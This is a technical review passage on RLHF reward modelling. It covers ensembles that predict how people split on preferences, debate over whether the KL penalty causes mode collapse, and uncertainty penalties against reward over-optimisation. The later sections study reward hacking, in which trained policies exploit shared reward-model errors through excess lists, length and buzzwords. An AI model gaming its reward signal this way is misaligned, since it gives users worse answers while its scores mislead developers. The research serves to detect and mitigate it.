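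The researchers built the set one model at a time. They fit the first model to the vote shares, fit each new one to the remaining error, and then readjusted all the weights. They trained eight reward models from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, summaries of Reddit posts, and PersonalLLM, which uses scores from other models instead of annotators. Sets of two to four models had a lower calibration error on new prompts than the lowest error possible for a single model that always votes for the majority. The improvement leveled off at around six models.

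That comparison is easier for the set than it sounds, because a model that votes all or nothing has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60:40 pair. An ordinary reward model with the right margin predicts 60% and has no error. The results therefore don't show that a set predicts splits better than one well-calibrated model. The set's advantage should appear after policy training, which the researchers approximated by having each reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed clearly within each set, though least among the Reddit models.

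### Does the KL penalty preserve diversity or destroy it?

Researchers disagree about whether the policy collapses to one answer, even though most of them start from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty leaves some probability on every answer the reference policy can produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But the theorem allows that probability to be tiny. With β = 0.1, an answer that 20% of people prefer keeps a probability of about one in a million.

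Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, blame the penalty for the loss of diversity. Removing it would reduce diversity further, because the policy would then give the top-scoring answer every time. But β controls both how sharply the policy favours high scores and how closely it follows the reference policy, so a developer who wants proportional answers has to set β to 1 and accept all the reference policy's imbalances.

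GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimal policy is itself collapsed, so a better training algorithm would only reach that collapse more reliably. They describe two ways this happens. When rewards differ, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. When rewards are equal, as they often are for answers that a program marks as correct, the policy keeps the reference policy's odds, so two correct solutions that start at 99:1 stay at 99:1 whatever the value of β.

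Their solution is to adjust the rewards. Two answers *y* and *z* are equally likely at the optimum if

$$r(y)-r(z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The method, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, chooses a good answer that the reference policy gives often and raises the rewards of rarer good answers until this equation holds. At odds of 99:1 and β = 0.1, the rarer answer needs an extra 0.46 in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and a model that designs molecules. It is designed to give good answers equal shares, so it would split the flatmate answers 50:50 instead of 60:40.

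*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives further evidence that the KL penalty need not cause collapse. It constructs a reward that is high for outputs the reference policy gives too rarely and low for those it gives too often. With that reward, the KL-penalised optimum exactly reproduces a target distribution with two separate peaks. The developer must know the target to construct this reward. *MaD-RL* (2026), which rewards a policy directly for matching a distribution, has the same requirement.

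The dispute is partly about the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), which many researchers associate with concentrating on one good answer. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse in reasoning models to this tendency and proposes an approximation to the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a forward penalty in reinforcement learning gives a different optimum, which may not cover all good answers either.

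The formula in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) makes it possible to check this on the flatmate prompt. With a forward penalty, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z^*(x)-r(x,y)}$$

where *Z** is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For a 60:40 split, an even-handed reference policy and β = 0.1, the policy gives A 89% of the time, compared with 98.3% under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.01 the figure is 98.8%. The forward penalty weakens amplification considerably, but a small enough β still produces something close to a one-answer policy.

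Forward KL may also lower performance. In the RLHF experiments of *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), it made training steadier but led to lower final performance than reverse KL. The researchers varied the penalty that keeps each update close to the policy that generated the training samples, so the result may not apply to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

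A small β can cause collapse even when the optimal policy is diverse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy with the invalid answers removed, which keeps all the variety among valid ones. A real network may be unable to represent that policy exactly, and the approximation it learns can collapse.

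Dymetman illustrates the compromise with five possible answers, three of them valid. One candidate policy gives a valid answer 93% of the time and splits probability among the valid answers in the same proportions as the reference policy. Another gives a valid answer 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. With the paper's numbers, the first policy scores higher when β is above about 0.064, and the second scores higher below that. When β is small enough, the five-point gain in validity outweighs any loss of variety.

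*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward. A policy learns more from outcomes it already produces often, so they become even more common. A follow-up, *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026), argues that entropy and KL terms don't directly control how often each outcome appears, and aims instead to make each outcome's frequency proportional to its reward.

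Other researchers have removed or weakened the penalty to restore diversity in reasoning models. According to *SAGE* (2026), this can widen the range of solutions but often destabilises training, which lowers first-attempt accuracy or leads the policy to exploit flaws in the reward.

This theory describes what training aims for, and it doesn't establish why deployed chatbots give answers as similar as those in *Artificial Hivemind*.

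### When favouring the majority is right

When annotators disagree because some make mistakes, amplification improves the policy. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagree on 37% of HH-RLHF comparisons and that much of this may be random error. If all the disagreement were random error and every annotator were equally error-prone, each would pick the better answer about 76% of the time. A proportional policy would then give the worse answer in about one case in four. An amplified policy, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, would give the worse answer in about one case in 77,000. Amplification here works much like a majority vote, but needs no extra labels.

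Always giving one answer can be reasonable even when users really disagree. A chatbot that always sends the flatmate message gives 60% of users the answer they prefer. If it sends that message only 60% of the time, without knowing who is asking, the share falls to 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Sampling answers in proportion to users' preferences works better when users can ask again or see several responses, and it keeps the same 40% from losing out every time. A developer could also show both answers at once, which a one-answer policy can't do.

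Varied answers also help when a policy can attempt a problem several times, for a similar reason. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem where 60% of preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a policy that always uses the majority method will fail however many times it tries.

A developer can't tell from single labels which of these situations applies. Policy training also amplifies the reward model's errors. Suppose 52% of people prefer A, but the reward model predicts 48%. With β = 0.01, the policy gives A 0.03% of the time, instead of the 99.97% that the correct prediction would produce.

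## Does estimating reward uncertainty prevent over-optimisation?

Penalising uncertain scores reduces but doesn't reliably prevent over-optimisation, in which a policy's scores keep rising while the quality of its answers falls. The penalty helps only if the uncertainty estimate is high for the answers whose scores are wrong. Reward models trained on the same labels often make the same mistakes with high confidence, so the penalty doesn't correct them.

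### How selection favours mistaken scores

Suppose two answers to a prompt each have a true reward of 1. The first is of a familiar kind, and its score is off by 0.1. The second is of a rare kind, and its score is off by 2. Both errors are equally likely to be up or down. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the second one whenever it scores 3, which is half the time. The kept answer therefore scores 2 on average, even though its true reward is always 1 and each answer's errors average zero.

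More candidates make this worse. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. With eight answers of each kind and independent errors, the probability that at least one rare answer scores 3 is 255/256. If the rare answers were worse, with a true reward of 0 and scores of 2 or −2, best-of-n sampling would replace good answers with bad ones.

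Quality often rises before it falls as the number of candidates grows, because small samples seldom contain a badly overrated answer. If one candidate in 100 is of a rare kind and half of those get inflated scores, the chance that a sample includes an inflated score is 5% with ten candidates, 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, attribute the rise and fall to untypical answers being selected more often as the sample grows.

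Scores for rare kinds of answer have larger errors because they are based on fewer labels. For a comparison that divides people evenly, a margin estimated from 1,000 labels is typically off by 0.06, and one estimated from ten labels by 0.6. The third arm in Zhu and colleagues' bandit is the extreme case, where one lucky win gives it the highest score. Rare answers are underrated just as often as they are overrated, but selecting for high scores discards the underrated ones. Reinforcement learning selects more gradually, by making high-scoring answers more common and then sampling more answers like them.

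To measure this effect, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023, *Helping or Herding?*) pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when one model picked the best of several answers, it rated its pick higher than the other models did, and models from different pretraining runs gave the lowest ratings. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

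### Ways to discount uncertain scores

The simplest remedy subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty *u* from the score:

$$r_{\text{adjusted}}=r-\lambda u$$

In the two-answer example, suppose the developer knows that the typical error is 0.1 for the familiar answer and 2 for the rare one. With λ = 1.5, the familiar answer always wins, because its adjusted score is at least 0.75 and the rare answer's is at most 0. With λ = 0.5, the rare answer still wins half the time.

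Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for combining the scores *r*₁ to *r_K* of an ensemble:

$$\bar r=\frac1K\sum_k r_k,\qquad \min_k r_k,\qquad \bar r-\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_k(r_k-\bar r)^2$$

Averaging the reward models' scores reduces errors that differ between models, but one very inflated score can still raise the average. Taking the minimum score guards against inflated scores as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average.

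Another approach gives answers with uncertain rewards less influence on training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples several answers to one prompt and converts each answer's score, *r_i*, into an advantage, (*r_i* − μ)/*s*, where μ and *s* are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The mean of the four answers' scores is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66.

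Their method estimates a noise variance *v_i* for each score. It subtracts the average noise variance from the group's variance, which leaves a signal variance *S*, and then calculates

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{S}{S+v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sqrt S}$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the long answer and 1 for the others, the long answer's advantage falls to 0.19, so the policy no longer learns much from it. But the score of 20 still inflates the group mean, so the good answer's advantage drops from −0.15 to −0.33 and the policy keeps learning to avoid it.

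### Deriving the ensemble rules from one objective

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three ensemble rules follow from one robust objective. Let *p* be the distribution of rewards that the model considers possible for an answer. An imagined adversary replaces *p* with another distribution *Q* to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays a price γ for each unit of KL divergence from *p*:

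$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward *r* by exp(−*r*/γ) and rescales, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Putting that choice back into the objective gives

$$\tilde r=-\gamma\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\gamma}\big]$$

When γ is very large, the adversary leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, so the result is close to the mean. As γ approaches zero, the adversary moves all the probability to the lowest reward, and that reward becomes the result. If *p* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(−μ/γ + σ²/(2γ²)), so the result is μ − σ²/(2γ), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2γ).

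Suppose four reward models score an answer 3 and a fifth scores it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| γ | Exact robust score | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 |

At γ = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far below the lowest of the five models' scores. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting γ equal to β, the weight of the KL penalty in policy training, so developers have one less number to tune. With the usual β of 0.01 to 0.1, λ would then be between 5 and 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used λ values of 0.5 and 0.1.

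The derivation requires a distribution of rewards whose variance tracks the model's epistemic uncertainty, and an ordinary reward model doesn't provide a distribution. Even with independent normal scores, an ensemble of five estimates the variance with a typical error of 71%. The derivation also assumes pessimism. If the developer averages over *p* without assuming an adversary, a similar derivation gives γ log E[exp(*r*/γ)], which raises the scores of uncertain answers.

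### What the first ensemble experiments found

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people to label the training data and judge the results. They trained much smaller reward models on 46,000 prompts with one label each, and in some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five models, trained on the same data for five epochs from different random seeds.

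For best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones, compared with a single reward model. The minimum and variance rules showed no over-optimisation, while the average did when labels were flipped. In policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, the minimum and variance rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which lowered performance significantly.

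Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Ensembles of five models raised this to 87.3% when the models shared a pretraining run and to 90% when each came from a different run. Averaging the models' scores usually worked about as well as more pessimistic ways of combining them. In reinforcement learning, the policy sometimes over-optimised even the ensembles from different pretraining runs.

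The ensembles failed because their members shared errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, the policy used lists in roughly half its answers. Summaries doubled in length, while a policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short ones with fewer numbers. All the members rewarded these patterns, so the spread of their scores could not be used to detect the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls but can err in the same direction on answers far from the training data.

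Single-label data add another source of shared error. If the flatmate prompt's only label favours B, five reward models that memorise it will all give B a large margin, and their scores will hardly differ. Some researchers train each model on a random resample of the data, which leaves out any given pair about 37% of the time. On average, about two of the five models would be trained without that label. Coste and colleagues trained every model on all the data because using less raised the validation loss.

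Ensembles also need more memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) investigates ways to estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use one reward model that predicts a mean μ and standard deviation σ for each answer. They measure uncertainty by how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent answers, on average:

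$$u=\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma\sigma'}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu-\mu')^2}{4(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2)}\right)\right]$$

where μ′ and σ′ belong to the other answers. They then subtract λ*u* from the mean during policy training. The reward models were based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on four public preference datasets. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then fell. With the new method it kept improving for longer, and its peak was higher than with ensembles of five reward models or two other alternatives.

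The overlap measure, though, gives a smaller penalty to answers with unusually high scores, which are the ones that selection tends to pick by mistake. If the other answers all have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, another answer like them has an uncertainty of 1. An answer with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an uncertainty of only 0.14, or 0.52 if its standard deviation is 3. Some of the improvement may come from better scores, since the new reward model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on RewardBench (84.2% against 82.9%).

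In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating uncertainty. After ordinary training, they fine-tune the reward model to lower the scores of the answers it rates highest out of 64 candidates, relative to answers from a reference policy, while still fitting the labels. Lowering a score that many labels support would make the fit much worse, so the reduction should mainly affect answers for which the labels provide little evidence.

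They tested this with 1-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimistic fine-tuning prevented the collapse that occurred without a KL penalty. But its best result was only 0.6 points above that of an ordinary reward model with the penalty, so the method mostly replaced a protection that developers already have.

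Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty from how unusual an answer is. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using answers that the chatbot Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave to school mathematics questions from GSM8K. The network's prediction error is low for familiar text and high for unusual text, and they subtract a multiple of it from the reward. The table gives the highest accuracy with any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy with 512 candidates.

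| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. Formatting may explain part of this. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer didn't use the required format. All three benchmarks have questions with correct answers. On an open-ended prompt, choosing the most typical answer would favour whatever the chatbot already writes most often.

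Pan and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates identify reliable scores. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of an answer's rating, and they used held-out ratings to set intervals that should contain 90% of ratings. They compared it with 12 other uncertainty methods, including dropout and ensembles, on the half of the test data where each method was most confident. For each method, they measured *R*², the share of variation in the ratings that the predictions explain.

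| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best earlier method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| New method | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The gains over the best earlier methods are small, and the scores cover different answers because each method selected its own half of the data. These results don't show whether the adjusted advantages prevent over-optimisation. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

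### When disagreement looks like ignorance

If an uncertainty estimate includes differences between people, penalising uncertainty can suppress an answer merely because people disagree about it. Suppose that, on a fixed scale of quality, the ready-made message to the flatmate has an average value of 1 and a variance of 4 across users, while a vague, inoffensive reply has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1. Subtracting half the variance gives the message −1 and the vague reply 0.45, so the vague reply ranks higher.

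More data wouldn't fix this, because the variance of 4 reflects real differences between users. A penalty only on uncertainty about the average rating would shrink as data accumulated. After 1,000 users had rated the message, the variance of its estimated average would be only 0.004, and the message would keep its lead. Policy training magnifies the mistake of penalising disagreement. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the message should be about 148 times as likely as the vague reply. With the penalty on disagreement, the vague reply becomes about two million times as likely as the message. The penalty does this by favouring bland answers over divisive ones, so it would cancel out if all the answers to a prompt were equally divisive.

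As shown earlier, one label per prompt isn't enough to tell how much of the variance comes from disagreement. A penalty on the total variance of the labels therefore treats a known 60:40 split between people the same as a 60% prediction that averages very different prompts. The penalty is also largest when people are evenly divided, because the total variance is then at its maximum of 0.25.

Several of these methods mix the model's lack of knowledge with disagreement in the labels. Sun and colleagues found that their model's uncertainty rose as they flipped more of the training labels, up to half. They count this as a success, but their method also uses that uncertainty to lower rewards during policy training. Pan and colleagues' intervals must cover the ratings people give, so they stay wide for a divisive answer however much data the model has. Ensembles are better in principle, because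 models that have all learned a 60:40 split will all give a margin of about 0.41. In practice, the variance in Coste and colleagues' ensembles started much higher when 25% of the labels were flipped, though some of the increase may be because the models learned less from noisier data.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, deliberately discounts rewards for both ensemble disagreement and variance among annotators. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators. Those tasks have a true reward, so disagreement among annotators can be a sign of error. On the flatmate prompt, users disagree because they want different things. A developer might still choose to avoid answers that some users strongly dislike, but that decision is about whose preferences count and needs a separate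 setting from the correction for the reward model's uncertainty.

Penalties based only on how unusual an answer is don't depend on how people voted. The method of Yu and colleagues is one example. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives another from the worst case over plausible errors in the reward model's final weights. If *h* is the model's representation of an answer and Σ describes how such representations vary under the reference policy, the penalty is proportional to

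$$\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

These penalties can still disadvantage a minority's preferred answer if the reference policy seldom produces it.

Most of these experiments judge policies by correct answers or by a single model's verdict, so they wouldn't reveal whether a penalty suppresses divisive answers. A developer with two people's labels on some prompts could instead penalise the variance estimated by Johnson and colleagues' pair predictor. If the predictor is calibrated, that variance excludes any disagreement between people that the model already predicts.
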